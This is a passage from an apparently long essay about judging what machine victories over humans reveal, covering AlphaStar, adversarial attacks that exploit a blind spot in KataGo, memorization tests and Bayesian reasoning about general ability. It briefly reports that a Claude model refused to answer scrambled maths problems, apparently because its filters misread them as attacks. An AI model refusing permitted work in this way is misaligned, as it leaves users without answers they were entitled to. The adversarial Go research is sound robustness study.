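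Vinyals and colleagues tested the limit on actions in two ways. First, they made a finished network that had only learned to imitate people play against itself with different limits. The official limit did not affect its performance. They also trained programs from the start with different limits. Tighter limits made the programs much worse, as expected, but so did looser ones. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that the programs with looser limits may have spent their training on fine control of individual units instead of learning varied strategies.

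Even the final AlphaStar kept some advantages over people. It could select any group of units at once, and it received facts that people have to infer or remember, such as an opponent's armour upgrades. Wünsch, who advised the team and co-authored the paper, judged its control excellent but not superhuman.

A time limit can also change what a game tests. In the thesis *AlphaStar*, Choi (2020), one of the program's developers, points out that chess without a time limit becomes a much simpler problem of brute-force search. With a microsecond per move, it becomes a contest in writing efficient code. To find out why a machine beats people at chess, a researcher has to use time limits that people play under.

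### Changing a problem the model may have seen

Researchers can test whether a language model relied on memory by changing a problem slightly, so that a stored answer is no longer correct. They can't easily cut the model's memory to the human level, because its facts are spread over billions of weights.

Not every change does this. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026), Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues disguised problems from the AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students. For example, they reversed the word order or mixed two problems together letter by letter, and told the models how to undo the change. On average, accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by up to 54% for models whose weights are public. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell by 52%, mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect its safety filters wrongly flagged the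 scrambled text as an attack.

These results mainly show how well the models can unscramble text. Gemini solved 99% of the 2024 problems when the lines ran alternately left to right and right to left, but only 65% when the text ran down one column and up the next, though the mathematics was identical. Running out of space also counted as a wrong answer. And once a model has unscrambled a problem, it has the original, whose answer it may have memorized, so a small drop in score doesn't rule out recall.

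*Fragile Reasoning* (2026) made smaller changes to school-level word problems, such as renaming the characters or writing "5 dollars" instead of "$5". Three models changed their answers on 28.8% to 45.1% of the problems. The worst was Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, and these results are weak evidence about the leading models of 2026. A changed answer doesn't prove that the first one came from memory, since a model that calculates carelessly would also be inconsistent.

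A better test makes recall and reasoning lead to different answers. Suppose a problem is to find the total price of four pens at $3 each. If the number of pens changes to five, a model that recalls the old answer will give $12, while one that calculates the answer will give $15. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) uses this method on problems that models have solved without writing out any reasoning. It changes one number in each problem and also includes a reworded version with the original numbers for comparison.

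Golikov and colleagues object that new numbers may make the arithmetic harder, so a wrong answer could be a slip in calculation. This is a fair objection to counting wrong answers, but it applies less to checking whether the model gives the old answer, because such a slip would rarely produce exactly that answer.

*ReverseMath* (2026) reverses a problem by hiding one of its numbers, supplying the original answer and making the hidden number the new unknown. If the original question is how much Ann spends on 4 pens at $3 each, the new one is how many $3 pens she bought for $12. The problem looks almost the same, but repeating the memorized answer no longer works. A computer can generate many such problems and check the answers. Earlier tests mostly changed problems without reversing them. GSM-Symbolic turned problems into templates with replaceable numbers, and people rewrote problems by hand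 for Math-Perturb.

Even a well-designed change can make memory look less important than it is. Suppose a model has memorized a share m of the original problems and can work out a share s of any set, whether it has memorized them or not. It then scores m + (1 − m)s on the originals and s on equally hard new versions. With 90% on the originals and 80% on the new versions,

m = (0.90 − 0.80) ÷ (1 − 0.80) = 0.5

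Under these simple assumptions, a drop of only ten points means that the model had memorized half the test. The drop is small because the model could have solved most of the memorized problems anyway.

Unpublished problems, like the private games of ARC-AGI-3, rule out exact recall from the start, though not help from similar problems.

### An opponent that beats the champion and loses to amateurs

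If a machine's skill comes from practice, it may fail in situations that the practice didn't cover. KataGo, the best publicly available Go program, was so strong that people had trouble finding such situations. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program to look for them (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022).

Their program, the adversary, played a very large number of games against a copy of KataGo that could not learn from them. It could also see which move KataGo's network would make in any position. When playing without search, KataGo would sometimes pass when passing ended the game and lost it, and the first version of the adversary learned to exploit this. Wang and colleagues blocked this trick and trained another adversary with about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

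The new adversary lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and captured the whole ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting far stronger than the best human players. In most of these games, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the end, often until one move before it lost the ring. Yet amateurs could beat the adversary, which played badly in every other way.

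People can use the trick too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the adversary's games and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. The expert won even after giving KataGo a head start of nine stones. A human professional with that head start would almost never lose. Others have since used the trick to beat several more Go programs.

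The ring attack shows that KataGo had not learned the general rule that people use to judge surrounded stones, evidently because its training games contained too few large rings. This gap in its experience supports the view that its ordinary victories also depend heavily on experience. KataGo still beats professionals who play normally, so the attack doesn't show that those victories were a fluke.

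The comparison with people is also uneven. Nobody can freeze a human champion and play a very large number of games against the copy to look for weaknesses, though anyone who could would probably find some. A frozen copy of KataGo can keep falling for the same trick, whereas a person who had lost one ring of stones would watch out for the next, and even a novice can understand a short explanation of the defence.

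KataGo's developers tried to teach it the defence. From December 2022 they started a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon lost nearly all its games, but after further training it won 47% of them again. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others:

| Defence | New attacker's wins | Positions KataGo examines per move |
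|---|---|---|
| Practice from hand-made ring positions | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of training against improving attackers | 42% | 65,536 |
| A different type of network | 78% | 65,536 |

The defended programs did well against attacks they had practised against, but lost to new versions of those attacks that people found no harder to handle. One new attacker won 81% of its games against the program that had gone through nine rounds of training, using less than 5% of that program's training computation. The same attacker won only 4% when the program searched eight times as many positions, so the defence made attacks harder. Changing the type of network did not remove the weakness, which suggests that self-play may be the cause. Self-play had also left a similar gap in OpenAI Five's practice. As of 2024, Tseng and colleagues had found no defence that held against new attackers, though they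 thought practice against a large enough variety of attacks might work.

### Adding more of one resource

A researcher can also vary a single resource over a wide range while keeping the rest of the machine the same. If performance rises steeply as that resource increases, the machine depends on it. Wang and colleagues varied the amount of search KataGo did during the ring attack in this way.

| Positions KataGo examines per move | Adversary's wins |
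|---|---|
| No search | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

The last two rows come from 50 games each, so the difference between them may be chance. Overall, more search helped, but KataGo still lost most of its games with 2,400 times as much, so extra computation was a poor replacement for the missing experience. At the highest setting, KataGo needs more than an hour per move even on expensive home computers.

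Against ordinary opponents, though, Wang and colleagues rate KataGo without search about level with one of the hundred best players in Europe. Tseng and colleagues report that it is superhuman when it searches only 64 positions per move. Kasparov, at three chess positions a second, would have examined 180 in a minute. Chess is not Go, and a position in KataGo's search isn't quite the same as a position in a grandmaster's head. But if the comparison is roughly right, KataGo would stay superhuman with a human amount of search, and its lead comes from what it learned in training.

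Vinyals and colleagues tested AlphaStar at three stages of training, so its ratings show the effect of training. After imitating people in 971,000 recorded games, it had an average rating of 3,699, above 84% of players. After 27 days of playing against other versions of itself, it was in the top 0.5%, and after 44 days its average rating was about 6,050. Better senses or faster actions can't explain this rise if the limits on what it could sense and how fast it could act stayed the same. But the extra training brought both more games and more varied opponents, and we can't tell from the three ratings how much each contributed.

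When performance stops rising in such measurements, something else is limiting the machine at that point. The factor being increased may still be necessary. For example, extra actions did not help AlphaStar, but it still needed the ones it had.

### Choosing the people to compare with

All four kinds of experiment need a human baseline, and the choice of baseline can change the conclusion. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019, *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*) compared Atari programs with human world records instead of the usual tester with two hours of practice, and argued that earlier claims of superhuman play might not be accurate. They also standardized the test conditions, because small changes such as a longer maximum playing time can greatly alter a program's score.

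On their scale, zero is the score of random play and 100% is the human record. *GDI* (2021) describes it as a capped score, so that a few very high scores can't offset many low ones. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) lists several later programs, whose median scores across 57 games range from about 25% to 51%. In a typical game, even the best of them got only about halfway from random play to the record. The results also vary widely by game. In Assault the programs reached the cap of 200%, while in Berzerk none got past 13%.

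World records are a demanding standard because a record is the best of many attempts by many people, while researchers usually report a program's average. Some record-holders have also practised for years, which makes them the better comparison for testing whether a machine can beat every human. The tester with two hours of practice is more suitable for judging how fast a machine learns, provided the machine also gets two hours.

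*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of what AI models know and can do in chemistry and biology, recommends that developers state how many people were tested for comparison, how well they did, and how their test differed from the machine's. Developers who tested no people should explain why and offer another comparison, such as expert judgment. Burnell and colleagues want people and machines to receive the same instructions, worked examples, answer format and tools.

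These rules make a comparison fairer, but finding out which route produced a result takes more information. A report could follow all of them and still leave out how long the people had practised, the detail that misled researchers about the chimpanzee Ayumu's memory. Knowing how much time people took and what they could look up would also help.

To identify which route produced a result, a researcher can compare two versions of the same machine that differ in only one resource. The machine's other advantages then affect both versions. This comparison doesn't require a completely fair contest between humans and machines. Canaan and colleagues conclude, probably correctly, that such a contest is impossible unless the machine is essentially a flesh-and-blood human.

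### Why shares of the credit may not add up

Even perfect experiments may not yield a statement like "60% experience and 40% computation". Training and search can partly replace each other, as Jones found with Hex. Suppose a program has far more of both than any person, and researchers measure how often it beats a champion after various cuts. These numbers are invented:

| Resources | Wins |
|---|---|
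| Machine-level experience and search | 90% |
| Search cut to human level | 85% |
| Experience cut to human level | 85% |
| Both cut | 10% |

Removing either resource alone lowers the program's performance by five percentage points, but removing both lowers it by 80. If the researchers credit each resource with only the loss from removing it alone, they account for ten points and leave 70 unexplained. The program clearly wins because of these resources, and either one would have been enough, but removing one at a time would lead the researchers to credit neither route with the victory.

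The shares can also add up to more than the actual lead. If the program needed both resources, cutting either one would bring its wins down to 10%. Each would then seem responsible for 80 points, for a total of 160, twice the lead.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide such credit in 1953. His method is to remove the resources in every possible order and average the loss that each causes. In the table, removing search loses five points if it goes first and 75 if it goes second, for an average of 40, and the same is true of experience. The shares now add up to 80. But no single experiment would produce a loss of 40 points, so the figure is a convention for sharing credit and doesn't predict the effect of removing a resource.

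The answer also depends on the opponent. A strong Go program would beat a weak amateur after almost any single cut, so testing it against amateurs would suggest that no resource matters much, even though the same cuts could decide every game against a champion.

A thorough test would therefore try combinations of cuts against several opponents. Five routes give 32 combinations, and many would require training the machine again, which could take 44 days each time for AlphaStar. Vinyals and colleagues tested its components with one race, one map and, judging by the speed of their system, only about two days of training. These tests may therefore miss components that matter a great deal after 44 days.

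## What a narrow victory says about general capability

People rarely wait for experiments like these before deciding what a machine's victory means. Their reasoning usually goes like this:

1. The machine beats people at chess.
2. People need intelligence to play chess well.
3. Therefore the machine is intelligent.

A machine's victory at chess implies general capability only if chess demands the same abilities of a machine as of a person. This unstated premise is the weak one, because there are several ways to play chess well. Kasparov relied on judgment and a little search, Deep Blue relied on an enormous amount of search, and a tablebase plays perfect endgames by looking up stored results.

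A task's difficulty for people is a poor guide to what a machine needs to do it. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that it was comparatively easy to make a computer play checkers like an adult, but difficult or impossible to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old.

The word "intelligent" is also ambiguous. The roboticist Brooks (2015), in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, borrows Marvin Minsky's term "suitcase words" for words that carry many meanings. In the second line of the argument, "intelligent" may mean only able to work out good moves, but in the conclusion most people take it to mean able to do well at a wide range of things.

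### Performance and competence

The argument feels natural because it works fairly well for people. Someone who can label a photograph "a baby with a stuffed toy" can also point to the baby and knows where to hold a bottle to feed it. Brooks described a 2014 program that could label such a picture correctly but could locate the baby only roughly. It might have given the same label to a collage of baby parts. Image programs can now outline the objects they name, but that took further research.

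In *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, Brooks (2017) describes a common mistake about AI. People hear that a machine has performed a task and assume it has the general competence of a person who could do the same. He had written in 2015 that computers play chess better than any human but have "nowhere near human level competence" at it. The chess programs of the time could not explain why a certain type of move was good, and could teach people only by playing against them.

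This is a little harsh, since explaining moves isn't part of the game, and backgammon players learned a lot from TD-Gammon. But a person who plays chess well can nearly always explain some of it to a beginner, so Brooks is right that we expect the two abilities to go together.

The same mistake can happen within a single game. Canaan and colleagues report that Mike Cook warned that OpenAI's Dota programs might seem better overall than they were because they did very well in a few parts of the game, such as team fights.

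Psychologists use Brooks's terms "performance" and "competence" somewhat differently. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, takes them from the linguist Noam Chomsky. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when tested. An English speaker who slips and says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Brooks mainly warns against overestimating machines, but Firestone's distinction also allows for machines whose performance understates their competence.

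Firestone gives several examples of machines whose successes were misleading. One system beat champion trivia players but placed Toronto in the United States. Others solved college-level mathematics problems but could fail to add 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1. A person who could not do that sum would have no chance at the harder problems, so a tester used to people would never think to include it.

### How much a win should change one's mind

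A victory can still be evidence of general ability. That evidence is weaker the more often a system without general ability would have won anyway.

Suppose companies build 1,000 new systems, of which 100 have general ability, and enter them all in the same contest. A general system wins 90% of the time. If a route is open, meaning that the systems have far more of some useful resource than people do, then 60% of the others win too. If the organizers close the route by cutting that resource to the human level, only 5% of the others win. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the route matters:

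| | Route open | Route closed |
|---|---|---|
| Winners among the 100 general systems | 90 | 90 |
| Winners among the 900 others | 540 | 45 |
| All winners | 630 | 135 |
| Share of winners with general ability | 14% | 67% |

Before the contest, the probability that any one system was general was 10%. A win with the route open raises it only to 14%:

(0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.60) = 0.14

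When the route is closed, the 0.60 drops to 0.05 and the answer becomes 0.67. A general system is only 1.5 times as likely to win as any other when the route is open, but 18 times as likely when it is closed. If both kinds of system were equally likely to win, even an impressive victory would be no evidence of general intelligence.

The example assumes that closing the route doesn't harm general systems, but it might, because they may rely on the same resource. If only 45% of them still won, the probability after a win would be 50% instead of 67%.

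The answer also depends on the starting probability, so two people who agree about everything that happened in a contest can still disagree about how likely the machine is to have general capability. Someone who began at 1% would reach only 15% after a win with the route closed, while someone who began at 50% would reach 60% even with the route open.

Canaan and colleagues conclude that nobody can infer human-level intelligence from success in any single game. They are clearly right if "infer" means "prove". But one win can still greatly raise the probability that a machine has such intelligence, if the organizers have ruled out the obvious ways to win without it.

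Further wins at the same game usually add little evidence of general capability. If Deep Blue won one chess game through search, it would probably win the next the same way, so ten wins are not ten independent pieces of evidence. Wins at very different tasks are stronger evidence, provided that no single advantage explains them all.

Even when a test closes one route to winning without general ability, some systems that lack it will still win through luck, another route or a flaw in the test. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* mentions a program that seemed to recognize skin cancer in photographs. A ruler in the picture was an important clue for the program, because pictures of harmless growths were less likely to include one. The program would have done much worse in a clinic where doctors put a ruler in every photograph, or in none.

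This kind of calculation is more useful for a new system that few people have tested on other tasks. It is unnecessary for Deep Blue, because we already know that Deep Blue could only play chess.

### What a win by each route predicts

If researchers know which route produced a win, they can say more about where the machine is likely to succeed next.

| Route | What a win shows | What it doesn't show | Where it predicts success |
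|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | The training method can learn this task from enough practice | That the system learns quickly, or copes with situations missing from its practice | Similar situations; after retraining, other tasks that a computer can simulate and score |
| Memory | The system holds the answer and can find it | That it could have worked the answer out | Other questions whose answers it has stored |
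| Computation | Search or repeated attempts can solve the problem in the time allowed | Good judgment where nobody can check the attempts | Other problems with exact rules or an automatic check |
| Input | The extra information makes the task much easier | Better decisions from the information people get | Other tasks in which the same sensors or data reveal what matters |
| Output | Speed or precision decides the task | Good planning | Other tasks that depend on timing and accuracy, under similar physical conditions |

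When a machine wins through experience or computation, its victory is often better evidence of what its developers can build next with the same method than of what else that machine can do. For example, the AlphaZero network that won at chess could not play Go, but someone who saw only that victory would have been right to expect its developers to train another network that could.

These predictions are safest for tasks with fixed rules. In *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, Brooks contrasts chess, where nothing unexpected can appear on the board, with driving, where a car may encounter a tornado, a tumbleweed or a sheet of styrofoam. A human driver handles such surprises with abilities that have nothing to do with driving. Brooks argues that a machine without such abilities needs training for each of a million rare events.

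Waymo's crash record suggests that a car can drive well without anything close to a human's general abilities. But Brooks points out that remote staff got self-driving cars in San Francisco out of trouble every couple of minutes. He also describes shops where customers could leave without going to a checkout, while workers in India watched videos to see what they had taken. When people do part of the work, a success is weaker evidence of what the machine can do.

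### The AI effect

One objection to this kind of explanation is that people can always find one. They tend to stop seeing an ability as a sign of intelligence once a machine has it, a habit known as the AI effect.

Canaan and colleagues describe a 1997 magazine article that judged Deep Blue's play differently in two games of the same match, although the computer searched for its moves in both. The article dismissed its play in the first game as calculation and "not artificial intelligence". It then praised the brilliance and creativity of the computer's win in the second game, where brute force supposedly helped less.

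In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks raised the objection in the journal *Nature*. *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?* (2026) quotes their view that hypotheses that retreat before each new success are "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism". According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they conclude that some current systems are generally intelligent by reasonable standards.

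Their complaint is fair when sceptics change the standard only because a machine has met it. But a success can also teach us something about the task. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion with a great deal of search and some hand-written rules, although many people had thought this would take something like human understanding. It was then reasonable to think that chess was a worse test of intelligence than it had seemed.

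Unlike a mere dismissal, an explanation that credits a machine's win to its experience, memory, computation or senses can be tested and proved wrong. If a program owes its skill to practice at one game, it should do badly when someone changes the rules. Such an explanation also does not imply that a machine stops being intelligent once people understand how it works, just as a complete theory of the brain would not make people less intelligent.

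Sceptics should still say in advance what result would change their minds. In his essay on the three laws, Brooks wrote that, by any reasonable definition, large language models "cannot reason at all". Claude Fable has since found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that blind guessing had practically no chance of finding. Anyone who still agrees with Brooks should explain what a model would have to do to count as reasoning.

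In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus replies to Chen and colleagues that success on benchmarks does not by itself entail general intelligence. This is true, but evidence can be strong without entailing the conclusion, as the 67% in the example shows. Chen and colleagues also don't rely on a single victory. In the University of California's account of their article, Johnson describes increasingly demanding kinds of evidence, from adequate conversation to gold-medal performance in olympiads.

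### Are experience and computation what intelligence is made of?

Another objection is that intelligence consists of experience, memory and computation, so it makes no sense to set them aside before judging a machine's intelligence. That would be like judging a weightlifter's strength without counting their muscles. A human brain also does an enormous amount of computation and has learned from years of experience.

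The best-known historical support for this view is Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, a pioneer of programs that learn by trial and error, argues that the same pattern has recurred over 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a problem into a program, which helps at first. Then progress slows, and a more general method that can use more computation overtakes it. Search and learning are the two methods that keep improving with more computation.

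In the 1970s, some entrants in a speech recognition contest used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, but they lost to statistical programs that did much more computation. Early computer vision programs looked for edges and simple shapes, and neural networks later replaced them. After Deep Blue's victory, researchers who had tried to give programs a human understanding of chess complained that "brute force" was not a general strategy. But about twenty years later, search and self-play succeeded at Go as well.

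Sutton's history shows that the methods are general, not that every system using them is. Programmers can apply search to chess, Go or delivery routes, but Deep Blue could apply it only to chess. Deep Blue is also an imperfect example of Sutton's lesson, because people had defined thousands of features for it, and Sutton acknowledges that learning played little part in its victory.

Sutton's own goal is to build agents that "can discover like we can", instead of agents that contain what people have already discovered. This requires more than large resources, since a chess tablebase has a great deal of memory but discovers nothing.

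Still, the objection is right that an advantage that comes from experience can also be general. GPT-6 Astra almost certainly owed its success at unfamiliar games to a vast amount of training, but its ability to learn those games was still real. In the example with 1,000 systems, an open route made a win weak evidence of general ability, but the win still raised the probability a little. Finding out whether experience has made a machine more general requires giving it new tasks, as Chollet recommends.

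### How much intelligence does chess take in people?

People also get better at chess by practising. If practice explains most of a grandmaster's skill, it seems inconsistent to admire the grandmaster's intelligence and dismiss the machine's.

Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues (2016), in *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill*, combined the results of 19 studies with 1,779 participants. They reported correlations, which are 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when they rise together perfectly:

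| Measure | Correlation with chess skill |
|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) | 0.24 |
| Short-term memory | 0.25 |
| Knowledge and comprehension | 0.22 |
| Processing speed | 0.24 |
| Average of these four | 0.24 |
| Full IQ test | 0.10 |
| Numerical ability | 0.35 |
| Verbal ability | 0.19 |
| Visual and spatial ability | 0.13 |

The correlation with fluid reasoning was 0.32 for unranked players and 0.14 for ranked ones, and 0.32 for young players and 0.11 for adults. The result for full IQ tests was not statistically significant. It came from only six correlations, including one of −0.51 in a small elite group. Without that one, the average would have been 0.24.

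In a correction with the same title, Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues (2018) lowered the average correlation for the four broad abilities from 0.24 to 0.22. The correlations with fluid reasoning and short-term memory remained statistically significant, but those with knowledge and processing speed did not.

A correlation of 0.22 is small. It means differences in these abilities account for about 5% of the differences in chess skill. On a scale like an IQ test's, a player better at chess than 84% of the others would on average score only about three points above the average player.

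Practice is more strongly related to chess skill. Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020), in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*, report an average correlation of 0.49 across six studies. After correcting for measurement error, practice accounts for about 34% of the differences between players. *Given that the detailed original criteria for deliberate practice have not changed*, which takes the other side in a long dispute, reports a figure of over 50% across several fields when researchers count only practice that meets a stricter definition. Even so, people need very different amounts of practice. Members of a chess club in Buenos Aires reported between 3,016 and 23,608 hours of practice before they became masters.

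Practice can also give a person a very narrow skill. Hambrick and colleagues mention a college student who could at first remember about seven random digits. After more than 200 hours of training, he could remember 79. But when researchers gave him letters instead, he could remember only about six, which nobody would have guessed from his performance with digits alone.

People often read too much into a grandmaster's victories, but we don't usually need a chess game to know that a grandmaster has general intelligence. We already know that nearly every adult can hold a conversation, cook a meal and learn a new card game. In terms of the earlier example, the starting probability that a person has general intelligence is close to 100%, so a win barely changes it. For an unfamiliar machine it may be 10%, so most of the evidence has to come from the victory.

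The low correlations also don't show that chess takes little intelligence. They compare chess players only with other chess players, and in the five studies that reported full IQ, the average was 120.5, compared with 100 in the general population. Similarly, eyesight may hardly predict skill among airline pilots, because airlines don't hire people who see badly. In the ranked groups, chess ratings also varied less than usual, which tends to lower a correlation. Because all the adult players were ranked and most of the young ones were not, we can't tell from these studies whether age or skill explains the difference between the two groups.

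In *The joint influence of intelligence and practice on skill development throughout the life span*, Vaci et al. (2019) followed chess players through their careers. With the same amount of practice, more intelligent players improved faster, reached a higher peak and declined less in old age. This fits Chollet's view that gaining skill efficiently is better evidence of intelligence than skill alone.

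### When a loss hides real ability

Testers can also make the opposite mistake and conclude too much from a machine's failure. Firestone compares this with a problem in studying infants. Babies drop their favourite toys because they can't control their hands well, but an observer could conclude that they know nothing about gravity. When psychologists show them an object that seems to float in the air, they stare at it for longer than at one that rests on a surface, apparently because they expected it to fall.

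Image programs have been similarly limited in the answers they could give. Some neural networks confidently labelled meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. The networks had to choose from a fixed list of labels, so they could not answer "black and white bars". When Zhou and Firestone gave people the same kind of restricted choice, people tended to pick the networks' labels more often than chance would predict.

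Differences in input can mislead in the same way. Changes to a picture that are too small for people to see can make a network mistake a cat for a dog. Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the human retina in front of several networks and looked for changes that would still fool them. The altered cats now had visible doglike features, and people who saw them briefly often called them dogs too. Part of the original difference therefore came from how people and networks receive a picture, through an eye or as a digital file, rather than from how they recognize animals.

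Language models can also fail for reasons like these. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites Hu and Frank's finding that a test's incidental demands can mask a model's abilities. For example, Claude Opus 4.6's refusals to answer scrambled mathematics problems show very little about its mathematical ability.

The earlier example also shows how much a loss should count. Suppose the route is closed, so that 95% of the systems without general ability lose. If only 10% of the general systems lose, a loss lowers the probability that a system is general from 10% to about 1%. But if an unsuitable interface makes 80% of the general systems lose too, the probability falls only to about 9%, so failing such a badly designed test is almost no evidence against general ability.

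Testers may also expect machines to do more than people can. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls this bias "anthropofabulation", which means scoring other minds against an inflated picture of human ability. It argues that researchers have examined machines' performance very critically but have rarely looked as hard at the human performance they compare it with.

A machine's defenders can blame any failure on the test, just as sceptics can explain away any success. The remedy is to improve the test and try again. Researchers once wondered whether chimpanzees failed to speak only because they had the wrong vocal tract, so they taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which made a real difference in ability between chimpanzees and humans much more likely.

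Even a careful test can give a result that later work calls into question. Kim and colleagues trained nine neural networks to judge whether two shapes were the same or different, and all of them did little or no better than chance. Firestone saw this as a real gap in ability, since neither poor input nor a restricted choice of answers could explain it. Some researchers thought that networks would need feedback connections, which carry signals back to earlier layers, to solve such problems. But Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, found that these connections might not be necessary. The failure of nine networks under particular conditions had not shown that every network of that kind would fail.

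### A narrow advantage can still matter a great deal

Whether a machine is generally intelligent and whether it is important are separate questions. Waymo's cars don't have to understand poetry to prevent injuries.

Narrow machines can also do great harm. If a thief steals a file of weakly protected passwords, a program that tests ten billion guesses a second can try every combination of eight lower-case letters in about 21 seconds. In August 2012, faulty trading software at the American firm Knight Capital sent a flood of unintended orders to the stock market and lost the firm more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. The software needed only speed and access to the market to do this, without general intelligence.

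An employer who wants to replace a worker has more reason to care about generality, because a job usually includes many small tasks besides the main one. Brooks observes that most successful AI systems have a person nearby who makes up for their weaknesses. A search engine user ignores the useless results, and a robot vacuum's owner picks it up when it gets stuck. A machine that is superhuman at the main task may still need such a person.

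For a specific danger, how a model reaches its answer may hardly matter. A model that recalls the recipe for a poison is as useful to a murderer as one that works it out from chemistry. The difference becomes important when the murderer asks for a poison that nobody has made before.

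## Systems that beat humans in many domains at once

A general-purpose model, one trained system that people use for many kinds of task, is harder to judge than a chess computer like Deep Blue. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists computer use, web browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work among the areas where the model leads. Astra also scores 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, and probably no single mathematician could match that score.

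One explanation for such breadth is that training on nearly everything has given the model a general ability that it can apply to new tasks. Another is that the model has learned thousands of separate skills, each from its own practice, and looks general because its developers left few gaps. Both explanations are consistent with a high score in a field that the training covered, but they predict different results in a field that it left out.

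### Two programming students

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a rival company, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 he was puzzled that models did so well on hard tests but had so little economic effect (*We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*). He said a model might fix a bug but introduce a second one, then fix the second and bring back the first.

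Sutskever compared two students who take up competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, solves every available problem, memorizes the techniques and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel and Sutskever agreed that the second student would have the better career. Sutskever thought models resemble the first student, only more so, because developers collect every contest problem ever set and then generate more.

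Sutskever suspected that developers create many training tasks that resemble the tests, perhaps without meaning to, because they want a new model to score well on its release. If the model then generalizes poorly, it will do much better on the tests than in real work. He said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

Sutskever accepted evolution as an explanation of the difference for vision and movement, since it gives people a head start. He thought that at five he could already recognize cars well enough to drive. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them, so he concluded that people probably have a better way of learning. This argument is good but not decisive, because a new skill can draw on old abilities. Programmers rely on language and planning, which people had long before computers.

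A year later, his verdict looks too strong for at least some tasks. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the typical successful human on most levels of ARC-AGI-3, whose games were new to both. Models have also been tested on Slay the Spire, a strategy video game in which the player builds a deck of cards. The game is almost ten years old, so models have trained on a great deal of writing about it. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI therefore also had models play the sequel, which came out in 2026. Astra won 35% of its games at the sequel's hardest setting and 17% at the original's hardest setting, which is more difficult.

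So Astra's skill can't all come from advice about the original game. But a sequel resembles the original, and the best human players still win about 95% of the time at the same setting. Sutskever's point about the amount of practice also holds, since nobody has trained a leading model on anywhere near as little data as a person gets.

Patel described two ways to respond when a model wins programming contests but shows poor judgment about real software. Developers can add training tasks that reward good judgment, then do the same for every other weakness they find. Or they can look for a training method that lets practice in one field improve performance in another. Companies that only added tasks could end up with a model that beats people in almost every field but still gains little in one field from practice in another.

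### Scores that rise together

A model that does better than another on one benchmark usually does better on most others. If a model's skills were entirely separate, one might expect some models to be strong in law and weak in physics, and others the reverse. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found that schoolchildren who got high marks in one subject tended to get high marks in others, and he explained this by a general factor, which he called g.

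Researchers have looked for a similar factor in language models. In 2023 David Ilić analysed the scores of more than 1,200 models and found that a single factor accounted for 85% of the differences between them. In the same year Ryan Burnell and three colleagues compared 29 models on 27 tasks and found separate factors for reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling. Both studies used models that are now very old.

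The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. In the method that Epoch published in 2025, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores, with only one C for each model.

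Epoch's method assumes a single scale, so it would produce an index even if general ability did not exist. The evidence for a common factor is how well one number predicts a model's scores on different benchmarks, and it predicts them only roughly. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra at first scored 166 overall, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1's 164. When Epoch used only mathematics benchmarks, Astra scored 170. When it used only software benchmarks, Astra scored 164, behind Fable 5.1's 167.

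These gaps are small compared with the progress between model generations. On Epoch's cybersecurity index, GPT-5.4, from March 2026, scores 157 and Astra scores 171. So models from different dates differ mostly in overall ability, while leading models from the same season differ more in their particular strengths.

### How separate skills could produce the same pattern

Scores can rise together without any skill helping another. Suppose a model's score in each subject has two parts. One depends on how much data and computation the developer paid for, and it is the same in every subject. The other varies independently from subject to subject. If the first part has a standard deviation of 15 points across models and the second has one of 5, the correlation between any two subjects is

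15² ÷ (15² + 5²) = 0.9

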